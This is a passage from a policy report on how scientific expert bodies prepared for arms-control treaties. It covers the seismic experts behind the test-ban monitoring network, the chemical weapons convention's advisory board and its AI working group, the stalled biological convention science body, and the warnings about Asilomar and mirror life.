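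Sweden formally proposed a group of experts on 22 April 1976. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976) contains the suggested terms of reference. The experts would specify a global network of existing and planned stations, the data the stations should supply, the links for sending it, and the procedures for analysing it at data centres. They would also work out how well such a system could detect and identify seismic events. The Swedish delegate said, "The responsibility of the group would be purely scientific." The experts would not judge whether the system was good enough to verify a ban, and a state could take part without accepting that it was.

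This separated the two matters that the experts of 1958 had combined, and it let governments with opposite views of a ban support the same work. In the same meeting, the British delegate said that seismologists could not tell explosions from earthquakes in an "area of darkness" below a certain magnitude, and that in some circumstances a 50-kiloton test might be hidden there. He thought national seismic means could not adequately verify a complete ban, but he welcomed the Swedish proposal, as did Canada and the Netherlands. The Committee created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July, which first met on 2 August.

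### How the group worked through the Cold War

Governments appointed the experts in the group, which made it an official forum, unlike the private Pugwash conferences of scientists. According to Console's list, only 16 countries attended the first session, including the United States but not the Soviet Union or Britain. Both had joined by the fourth session, in the summer of 1977, and China was taking part by 1986. Countries outside the negotiating body could also take part, including Norway, which was well placed to record Soviet tests.

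The group usually met in Geneva twice a year, for one or two weeks, and sent the diplomats a progress report after each session. Longer reports followed in 1978, 1979 and 1984. Its leadership hardly changed. Ulf Ericsson of Sweden chaired the group until he died in 1982, Dahlman chaired it from 1983, and the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary for all twenty years.

Members did most of the work between sessions, in national laboratories and five study groups. Each group had two leaders, and in three groups they came from opposite sides of the Iron Curtain: Canada and East Germany, West Germany and Czechoslovakia, Norway and Bulgaria. Members visited each other's observatories at workshops, and an American member, Donald Springer, invited everyone to a reception at his hotel once a session.

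The scientists also showed diplomats what they were doing. In 1985 NORSAR, the Norwegian institute where Ringdal worked, held a workshop for the whole Conference on Disarmament, and 84 people from 41 countries attended. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, recounts that the institute had just opened a new kind of small seismic array, a cluster of seismometers that can detect weaker signals than a single one can. The United States had funded NORSAR's original, much larger array. When it cut that funding in 1976, NORSAR's staff worked with American scientists on the smaller design, which other countries later copied.

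The group was never fully independent of the politics. In March 1986 some delegations insisted that its work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty. Others replied that such matters lay outside its technical responsibilities. The group's progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) states both positions without naming the delegations or deciding between them, and the group continued its work.

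### Three worldwide tests

From the start the group distinguished two kinds of data. Level I data are a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and size. Level II data are mainly the recorded waveforms, which are far more informative but far bulkier. In the 1970s stations could routinely send only Level I data, by telex over the network that weather services used. The group repeated its large tests as the technology improved.

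| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | From 1 January 1995 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 by August 1996 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
| Data | Level I | Levels I and II | Mainly waveforms, sent continuously or on request |
| International data centres | Washington, Moscow, Stockholm | The same three and Canberra | One, near Washington |

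The first test was mostly about communication. Analysts measured the signals at their own stations, and national centres sent the results over the weather network. The three international centres calculated each event's location and sent lists back to everyone. *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment* (Romney, Huszar and colleagues, 1986) describes how staff at the Washington centre prepared by writing new software, because the old program could not read all the agreed measurements. It also notes that the test's message format became part of the 1985 edition of the International Seismic Code, which benefited ordinary earthquake research at once.

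The weather network transmitted Level I data reliably in many but not all parts of the world. Agreeing on what the test had shown took longer than running it. The centres finished their bulletins in January 1985, but redrafting delayed the full report until August 1986. That month the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data as well, and in 1987 the group decided to test such an exchange.

Preparations for the second test included a one-week rehearsal with 24 countries in late 1990, as the group told the Conference on Disarmament. The full test ran for 42 days of data. National centres sent about 500 megabytes, including more than 80,000 pieces of waveform, and the satellite link between Moscow and Washington opened a week after the start. The group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) is frank about the faults:

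- About a fifth of the signal reports arrived after the deadline, and the final bulletins usually came out a day or two later than the planned seven days.
- Analysts could not match more than half of the reported signals to any event.
- The four centres worked from the same data but did not get the same results. Only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four centres' lists.
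- About half of the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, while Africa and South America had few.
- The weather network coped poorly with large volumes of data.

The group had also not yet studied how to use such data to tell explosions from earthquakes, the problem that had divided the experts in 1958.

The group changed the design before the third test. A single international centre replaced the four, which removed the need to reconcile their results, and dedicated links replaced the weather network. About 50 primary stations would detect events, and 100 to 150 auxiliary stations would supply more data when the centre asked for it. The group set out this plan in the UN's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994), addressed to the committee that had just begun to negotiate the treaty.

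The third test showed that one centre could handle the expected volume of data and publish a bulletin every day. Ringdal (1996), in *Monitoring a CTBT*, wrote that finding participants was harder and took much longer than expected, and that many countries joined only with money or technical help from another. The group's final assessment, the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), found that coverage was still uneven, data security needed work, and the communication links cost more than they should. The centre also needed better ways to estimate an event's magnitude and depth. Depth helps distinguish earthquakes from explosions because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill.

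According to Ringdal, the group had also learned from the earlier tests that it had to plan the evaluation before building the system. He thought the best evaluators were experts who knew the system well but did not operate it.

### What passed into the treaty

The politics changed quickly after the Cold War. The Soviet Union exploded its last nuclear device on 24 October 1990, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. A question about the test in the Norwegian parliament led the foreign minister to order an expert study of a test ban, which NORSAR helped lead. In August 1993 the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate a ban in Geneva, according to SIPRI, and the UN General Assembly unanimously supported this in December. The negotiating committee first met in January 1994, under a mandate that required it to take the group's work into account, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive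 Test Ban Treaty* (1996).

The negotiators gave the treaty a seismic network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations and one international data centre, much as the group had proposed. By August 1996, 32 of those primary stations and 38 of the auxiliary ones were already running as part of the third test. The share of auxiliary stations was low because the test had drawn too many of its own from North America, Europe and Australia, where they were easy to get. Negotiators also added three other kinds of sensor, for sound waves in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The prototype data centre was flexible enough to take in their data too.

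The treaty also kept measurement separate from judgement. In the 1984 trial, each country received all the data and was to decide for itself whether a nuclear test had taken place. Under the treaty, member states still decide this, rather than the organization that runs the network. Ringdal and his co-authors contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose own staff assess compliance. The arrangement favours states with good seismologists. Norway, for example, has NORSAR analyse suspicious events for its foreign ministry.

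The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It still has not entered into force, because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it first have not done so. A preparatory commission in Vienna nevertheless took over the monitoring system. The prototype centre listed 99,212 events before it stopped running in February 2000, and it had handed over all its software by early 2002. Ringdal and colleagues report that the commission had certified 303 of the 337 planned facilities by November 2021.

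The network has worked well. It detected nuclear explosions by India and Pakistan in 1998, when its data centre was still a prototype, and all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. It also supplied data on the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, the Japanese earthquake of 2011 and, according to the treaty's organization (the CTBTO), the eruption of Hunga Tonga-Hunga Haʻapai in 2022. These civil uses give governments a reason to keep paying for stations while the treaty is not in force. But nobody can demand an on-site inspection until it takes effect, so there is still no legal way to settle the ambiguous cases that worried the experts in 1958.

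### Was the preparation in time?

The American panel's report of April 1958 is the earliest document that can count as a scientific warning, because it stated how small an explosion a state might be able to hide. The need dates from January 1994, when negotiations opened.

| Measure | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | April 1958 to January 1994 | 35 years 9 months |
| Start delay | April to July 1958 | 3 months |
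| Preparation time | July 1958 to January 1995 | 36 years 6 months |

Delay and preparation together took a year longer than the warning time, so the best-known case of early preparation narrowly fails the test, mainly because the table counts the network as working only from its third test. On their first day, the negotiators needed only a design that somebody had tried out, and they had had one since June 1991, two and a half years before the talks began. The full system had been running for 20 months when the General Assembly voted.

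Preparation began 18 years before the group existed. The group then took another 18 years and 5 months to get from its first session to the start of the third test. A group founded in 1994, with better computers and no Cold War, would have worked faster, but probably not fast enough for a treaty that took less than three years to negotiate.

### Did the technical work replace a ban?

Nuclear powers supported the group while they continued testing. By the time the UN adopted the treaty, states had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests. A government that did not want a ban could say that the scientists had not finished, and the group could not contradict it because its terms barred it from judging whether the system was good enough. The delegations that called the work "organically linked" to a treaty in 1986 may have had this in mind. Britain's position in 1976 also fits the suspicion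 that governments used the study to delay a ban. Britain backed the study while arguing that a ban could not be verified, and its experts had separately explained why nuclear powers might still want to test.

But that explanation also counts against the suspicion. If states had military reasons to keep testing, they would probably have done so without a group of seismologists to point to. The group had no power to delay negotiations, and its work made the treaty easier to write when the nuclear powers changed their minds in 1993. Some governments probably found the group convenient, but there is little sign that it postponed a ban. The evidence is one-sided, though, because Console, Ringdal and Mykkeltveit all belonged to the group whose success they describe.

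Governments paid for decades of work without knowing whether anyone would use it. Seismologists could accept this uncertainty more easily than most, because better stations and shared data helped them study earthquakes whatever the diplomats did.

### Where the likeness to AI fails

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) calls the group a prime example of a scientific expert group and mentions it alongside the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The institutes' joint tests of AI models already resemble the seismologists' trials in some ways, which is a reason to propose a similar group for AI. But the seismologists had three advantages that AI testers lack.

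Most importantly, what the seismologists were measuring did not change. A five-kiloton explosion in a given kind of rock sent out the same waves in 1995 as in 1958, so every recording remained useful and the estimates could keep improving. The SIPRI study's figure of 50 to 100 stations was still about right when the treaty was written 27 years later. AI capabilities change while people are measuring them, as AISI found with its hardest cyber range. Seven years, the interval between the first two seismic tests, would cover about 18 doublings at the rate AISI estimated in February 2026.

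Seismic waves also cross borders, so Norwegian stations could record Soviet tests without Soviet permission. An AI institute, by contrast, can examine a private model only if the developer or its government allows it. The seismologists also tested their system mainly on earthquakes, which happen every day and do not embarrass governments. The nearest equivalent for AI is an artificial exercise that someone has to design, and a state or company may be least willing to share the most informative results.

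An AI group modelled on the seismologists therefore could not spend eighteen years perfecting one instrument. But it could copy their division of labour, in which scientists from rival states agree on how to measure and exchange results, and each government decides what the results mean.

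## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with a scientific board, one without

The seismologists in Geneva prepared for a future treaty, but the treaties on chemical and biological weapons are already in force, and their members must work out how old bans apply to new science. Nearly every state belongs to both. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 189, according to CBW Events (2025), a news service by the researcher Richard Guthrie. Unlike the biological convention, the chemical convention has a permanent organization, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and a board of scientists to advise it.

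### How the chemical convention's board works

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board, which first met in 1998. The OPCW's Director-General appoints the members for their expertise, after consulting the member states. According to the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026), the 25 members serve in a personal capacity on rotating terms, with an informal balance of regions and genders. At a UNIDIR event in August 2026, speakers said that when such advisers disagree, recording the dissent in the final report is often more useful than hiding it.

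The Director-General can set up a temporary working group, with a fixed end date, for a subject that needs other specialists. *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), a blog article, lists past groups on verification, biological toxins and the merging of chemistry with biology. Another group, on education, led the OPCW to create a separate advisory board for that subject.

The board advises the Director-General. Every five years it also writes a report on new science for a review conference of all members, and the Director-General publishes a response. For a finding to become a rule, a government has to turn it into a proposal. The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can recommend the proposal to the annual conference of all members. If the conference cannot reach consensus, it can approve the proposal by a two-thirds majority of those voting for or against.

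### Nineteen years from a siege to a decision

The convention bans toxic chemicals as weapons but allows them for a few purposes, such as "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Tear gas is the obvious example, since it irritates the eyes and wears off quickly. The convention does not explicitly allow or ban police use of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as anaesthetics and strong opioids.

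On 26 October 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping such a chemical into the building. Russia's health minister said it was based on fentanyl, an opioid. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas.

The board later advised that "non-lethal" was the wrong word for these chemicals, because their effect depends on the dose. An amount that makes one person unconscious can stop another's breathing. An anaesthetist adjusts the dose for each patient, but nobody can control how much each person in a crowded theatre inhales. The board also considered the technical discussion finished. Whether "law enforcement" covered such use was a legal question that scientists could not answer.

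Australia took up that question in 2014, and Switzerland, the United States and others joined it. They proposed a common reading of the existing text rather than an amendment to the convention. The Executive Council recommended it in March 2021, and the conference adopted it on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia voted against it. Under the decision, spraying these chemicals as an aerosol does not count as law enforcement, a purpose the convention permits.

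The decision came 19 years and one month after the siege. If the siege is the date of need, the date of the first warning doesn't affect this figure, because moving it changes the warning time and the total delay equally. The board existed throughout, so having a board does not make states act quickly. Its advice did make it hard for a government to argue that the science was still unclear, which probably helped the Australians win votes, though collecting them still took seven years.

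### The board's working group on AI

The board's interest in AI developed slowly. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the working group's final report, traces it to 2012, when the board noted the growth of shared data and chemical databases. In April 2018 the board devoted a section of its review conference report to big data, informatics and AI, and recommended that the OPCW keep assessing them. A two-day workshop followed in June 2022. On the board's recommendation, the Director-General then created a working group (OPCW, 2025). He did not need a vote to do so, and announced the group to the Executive Council in July 2024.

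The group worked from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and included board members, academics and people from the technology and chemical industries. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a board member, chaired the group, with Hajar Mousannif as vice-chair. It met twice in the Netherlands and once in Shanghai, and heard 26 presentations. The European Union and the United States helped pay for its work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. Rival governments were thus willing to support a technical study that did not commit them to any action.

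Slides from the OPCW (2026) show four subgroups, led by scientists from Australia, South Korea, South Africa and Austria. One studied automated laboratories and AI that plans chemical syntheses. The others covered the OPCW's own data, the use of AI to identify chemicals, and simulations for training. Each subgroup asked what helpful or harmful things people could now do that had been impossible before.

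The group published its findings in March 2026. AI already helps chemists find ways to make a substance and predict how toxic it will be. This could help the OPCW anticipate new threats, but it could also save attackers time and reduce the expertise they need. Automated laboratories may be the most important development for inspectors. If these laboratories need fewer skilled chemists and customers can operate them remotely, the familiar signs of a weapons programme may change.

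The group deliberately covered only current and near-term developments, not speculative ones. That makes its advice easier to act on but less useful as an early warning. Its summary and recommendations contain no capability forecast.

Half of the 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own tools, staff and training. For example, the group wants an AI system to read the declarations that states submit about their chemicals, with experts checking every record. It also advises hiring data scientists and software engineers. Other recommendations look outward:

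- The OPCW should compile signs of AI misuse for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on synthesis-planning platforms.
- It should keep a list of the companies that offer such platforms, especially those that do not check who their users are, and explain the risks to them.
- Countries with advanced AI should pair up with countries that are still developing it.

The group did not ask states to accept a new prohibition in any of its 16 recommendations. The OPCW's staff can therefore begin much of the work without a decision like the one in 2021, although new posts cost money. The group's first recommendation is to keep monitoring AI after its mandate ends, because it thought no single assessment could stay sufficient for long.

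### Why the biological convention has no board

The states that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no organization, inspectors or advisers. Under Article XII, review conferences should take new science into account, but they meet only about every five years. From the 1990s, states negotiated a protocol to add verification, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. States created a support unit with three staff in 2006, and it now has four. They also planned a two-day meeting of experts on science for each year from 2018 to 2020 (United Nations, 2019).

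The 2022 review conference finally set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification and science among its seven topics. The conference also decided to develop two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and the other to support international cooperation. Poorer members hope the second will give them better access to biotechnology. In August 2026 delegates reordered paragraphs so that the texts on the two mechanisms would match. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) takes this as a sign that the two are closely linked politically. A state that wants progress on one may hold back on the other.

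The BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) describes a scientific body with two permanent parts. Each member state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would write a yearly review by consensus, including any minority views. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 of these experts would do the more focused work. Temporary groups could study narrow subjects, as in the OPCW. All the experts would serve as individuals, and the body could give advice but not make policy. The support unit would grow from four to seven staff.

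This hybrid is a compromise between openness and speed. States that fear exclusion can send someone to the large group, and the small committee is meant to get the reports written. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) says the body must be independent and free to bring in extra expertise when needed. The October 2025 draft only partly met those conditions. It let the review conference choose broad themes by consensus, so one government could block a theme it disliked.

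### Who objected, and to what

The working group also decides by consensus. *Derailment of the Fifth Working Group* (Council on Strategic Risks, 2025) reports that a single state, which it does not name, undid the progress of the December 2024 session. That same month, biologists published a warning about mirror life, hypothetical microbes made of mirror-image molecules, and the convention had no scientific body to assess it. The review conference had hoped for a final report by the end of 2025, but the December session that year closed without one, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). In February 2026 Russia called the discussion of the scientific body a "first reading", implying that the real negotiation had yet to begin. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, rejected this (CBW Events, 2026).

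By August 2026 the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in recent sessions. Some of their demands had little to do with scientific advice. Russia, for example, wanted the group to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad, and Iran submitted a paper on attacks against medical and biological facilities. Economic sanctions and export controls were another obstacle. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale might help someone make weapons. States have argued about this for decades, and because the draft needs consensus, the dispute can hold up the whole text, including the parts on scientific advice.

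The United States also had reservations. It raised questions about "legally-binding" verification and opposed wording that would let the cooperation fund take money from sources other than member states. It was the only delegation not to accept a compromise on the geographical and gender balance of the scientific experts. Yet in December 2025 it had held an event on its President's proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the convention, according to CBW Events (2025).

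The disputes about the scientific body were mostly about control. Some delegations wanted it to report every year, others only to the five-yearly review conference. In August they agreed that it would report annually to member states, and the review conference would later receive a compilation of these reports. They also settled how to fill places on the committee and allowed temporary groups, but could not decide what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. Meyer postponed the two hardest subjects: where the new bodies would need consensus, and what powers the annual meeting of member states would have over them.

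By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed 93.5 percent of the report's text, either formally or in informal talks, but even the formally agreed paragraphs bind nobody until the whole report is agreed. At the start of December 2026 the group had one session left, from 7 to 11 December. If it succeeds, the 2027 review conference can create the body. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, fears that if it fails "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie of CBW Events thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. The protocol has no equivalent of the cooperation article that ties the two mechanisms together.

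### Meetings outside the treaties

Scientists have meanwhile tried out what a biological board might do. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to act as a trial advisory body for the convention and assess AI. They recommended continuous monitoring of AI, much as the OPCW's group did two years later. The trial showed that a varied group can produce such advice, but its members did not have to consider the consensus rule or the wishes of nominating governments.

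Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, started the Spiez Convergence conferences in 2014. Academic and industrial scientists describe new work in chemistry and biology, and arms control diplomats and officials discuss what it means for the chemical and biological weapons conventions. "Convergence" refers to the way the two sciences are starting to overlap, as chemists increasingly use living cells to make substances and biologists assemble genetic material by chemical synthesis. An invitation to one of these conferences led a drug-discovery company to consider how someone might misuse its AI model. Its scientists realised that a tool designed to avoid toxic molecules could also help a person look for them.

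Such conferences can reach people who have never thought of their work as relevant to weapons. But they depend on the organisers inviting the right people, and no government has to respond to what it hears there.

### How much difference the board made

For AI, most of the dates can be the same for both treaties. The board's April 2018 report can count as the first warning, though it was mild. The date of need is August 2026 at the latest, when Meyer told delegates about recent reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature. The first meetings in the table are the board's workshop and the opening session of the biological working group.

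| Measure | Chemical convention | Biological convention |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | April 2018 to August 2026: 8 years 4 months | The same |
| Start delay | April 2018 to June 2022: 4 years 2 months | April 2018 to March 2023: 4 years 11 months |
| Preparation time by December 2026 | At least 4 years 6 months | At least 3 years 9 months |

Neither treaty has a working instrument for AI yet, so both fail the test. Setting an earlier date for when one is needed would only make them later. But the chemical convention's members have a detailed assessment with recommendations, while the biological convention's members are still negotiating the body that could write one. That body would also be useful for subjects other than AI, so the test measures only part of its value.

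The board deserves some credit for this lead. It kept AI on the agenda for 12 years before the working group began, and in the earlier case it settled the medical facts about incapacitating chemicals. But the chemical convention has other advantages that probably matter more.

The chemical convention has a permanent organization, the OPCW, so its Director-General could create an AI group without asking every member and give it staff support. When the scientific board finds a better way to identify a chemical, OPCW inspectors can use it for verification, whereas the biological convention has no inspectors. The chemical convention's 2021 decision also passed despite ten votes against it, but under the biological convention's practice, one vote against would have blocked it.

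These advantages are hard to separate, because the states that drafted the chemical convention created the board, the inspectors and the organization together. They may have done so because they were already willing to accept outside scrutiny. The biological convention has had some success without any of the three. CBW Events points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit.

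A scientific board for the biological convention would therefore probably do more to inform diplomats than to help them agree on action. Under the October 2025 draft, its mandate would last only until the following review conference, which Meyer expects in 2032, unless the members agreed to renew it.

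## Mirror life and Asilomar: biologists who warned before the capability existed

The scientists who advise the weapons conventions work within procedures that governments control. But twice in the past fifty years, biologists have warned about their own field before any government asked them to. In 1974 they asked each other to stop certain experiments in genetic engineering, and in 2024 they advised against ever creating mirror life, cells built from mirror-image molecules. The biologists of 1974 already had the new technique and did not know whether it was dangerous, while those of 2024 feared a catastrophe from something that nobody would be able to make for at least ten years.

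### The pause of 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University reported making the first such molecules in 1972. Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he put the experiment off. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a method simple enough for many laboratories to copy. Biologists who heard about it at a conference that June asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks.

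The Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in the journal *Science* asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that their concern was based on potential rather than demonstrated risks. They could not enforce the pause, but as far as anyone knows, researchers kept to it.

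### What Asilomar settled and what it left out

About 140 people met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. Most were molecular biologists, but the organisers also invited some lawyers and journalists. About a third of the participants came from outside the United States, including a few from the Soviet Union. Many were impatient to start again, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, now argued for dropping the restrictions. On the last evening the lawyers explained who might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill, which made participants more willing to reach a general agreement.

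The participants agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets. Others were biological, above all the use of bacteria too weakened to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed to postpone a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, held its first meeting the day after the conference. It turned the agreement into detailed guidelines, which the NIH issued on 23 June 1976. The guidelines were binding only on NIH-funded laboratories, so Genentech, the first company founded to sell products of the new technique, could choose whether to comply. It had opened two months earlier. The NIH began to relax the rules in 1979, after years of experiments without a known accident.

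Watson came to regard the episode as a fuss about nothing, while Berg believed that the caution had earned the public's trust and let the research continue. The absence of accidents fits both views, since there would have been none if the bacteria were harmless or if the precautions worked.

Asilomar's organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. No diplomats negotiated, and most countries had nobody there. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the meeting, while the Soviet Union was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the new methods. Ordinary citizens had no say either, and in July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month pause on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT.

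The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days, but it also meant that the rules protected people from careless scientists and not from hostile governments. In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, and this time the organisers put weapons and AI on the programme. Participants also discussed mirror life, ten weeks after the warning about it.

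### Why biologists fear mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Life almost always uses only one of them. Chemists can already make many mirror-image molecules, which are useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody has made a mirror organism. One could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

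Informal discussion of the danger goes back decades. Focus.ua's *Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея*, a Ukrainian article based on one in BBC Science Focus, dates the first warning to 1992. Yet in February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation and chose mirror bacteria as a strong candidate, according to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The foundation awarded a grant for work on mirror cells that year, and McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that some of the grant holders later changed their minds. Ornes also reports that Open Philanthropy began to pay Kevin Esvelt of MIT in 2019 to study biological risks, including this one.

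The public warning came on 12 December 2024, when *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), an article by 38 researchers that summarized a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely react to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it either, and most antibiotics would fail. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. The researchers called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" but could not rule this out.

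Most of the authors had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had stopped her work on mirror cells, according to ZME Science. The warning was more credible than one from outsiders because some of them were giving up research they had wanted to do.

Adamala and colleagues recommended in 2024 that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They also opposed making certain components, such as a complete mirror genome. They proposed no new limits on mirror molecules for medicine or on most research into synthetic cells. The Asilomar participants had let most experiments go ahead with better containment, but Adamala and colleagues rejected that solution for mirror bacteria because laboratories have accidents and somebody else could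 undo any deliberate weakening of the bacteria.

### How far off is it?

The scientists who warned about mirror life estimated that the capability was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives a range of 10 to 30 years and a cost of about half a billion dollars.

"At least a decade" is a lower limit without a probability, so nobody can check it as a capability forecast before 2034. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeated the figure unchanged 14 months later, in February 2026. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota also reported that it had assembled a synthetic cell, SpudCell, from non-living chemicals, and that the cell could grow and divide for a few generations. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary from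 the National University of Singapore, stresses that SpudCell is neither mirror life nor truly alive, but counts it among the reasons why the time left may be shorter than people first thought. The commentary also cites a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which argued that an AI model more capable than any then available could shorten the work considerably.

### From the warning to a funding ban

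The British government held a roundtable on mirror life in January 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. Scientists then organised larger meetings. Nearly a hundred people met in Paris in June 2025, and a conference in Manchester that September had "science diplomacy" on its agenda, Nautilus reported. The US National Academies held a two-day workshop in Washington at the end of that month. The National University of Singapore co-hosted another meeting on 28 and 29 September 2026.

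International bodies took longer, with WHO publishing its position on 5 February 2026 and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* following on 9 March. The board proposed a global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone could cross them. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, though none of these bodies can bind a government.

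The United States took the firmest step by any state when it adopted the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026. The policy bars federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. Mirror organisms appear only in a footnote, as one example of such an agent. Researchers who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies had until mid-January 2027 to write their own detailed rules.

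The policy has the same gap as the guidelines of 1976. It covers federally funded research, and the government acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. Institutions that receive federal money must still report such work each year, even if somebody else pays for it. The policy also allows purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity that the government distrusts.

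The policy also bars federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern", but Adamala and colleagues wanted any research on defences to be open and international. By WHO's count, their own group had members in nine countries, including China. If American officials apply the label to China, scientists in the two countries could still agree that nobody should build a mirror cell, but they would find it harder to study the risk together.

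### Too early, or too broad?

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, thought that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and that the alarm was premature, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria. British government advisers have raised a related doubt, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*: reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect cells.

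The biologists who gave the warning had already considered whether a mirror organism could find enough food. They replied that many environments, including the insides of animals, contain enough nutrients without any handedness, and that freedom from predators might outweigh a poor diet. Neither side can settle this by experiment, because that would mean creating the organism and seeing whether it spreads. Researchers can safely test parts of the question, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, but such tests cannot show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or a lake.

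Speakers at the Washington workshop raised many of these doubts. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) attributes each point to individual speakers, since the participants did not try to reach a consensus. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Romy Chakraborty thought it premature to identify measures to reduce the risk. James Smith, who co-wrote the warning, wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence. Ellington, who doubted that the danger was near, suggested that one such milestone might be a mirror ribosome, the machine with which a cell makes proteins.

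Smith represented the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that had asked the National Academies to hold the workshop. Eleven of the article's authors form the fund's advisory committee. This link between the people giving the warning and those funding its discussion also troubled participants at the 2026 Geneva Science Diplomacy Week, a training programme. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) notes that public research agencies in the United States, China and Europe paid for early mirror biology, while much of the recent campaign about its risks is associated with philanthropies focused on existential risk. The funding is a good reason to seek independent assessments, but it does not show that the warning is wrong. The workshop also published plenty of dissent from its sponsor's view.

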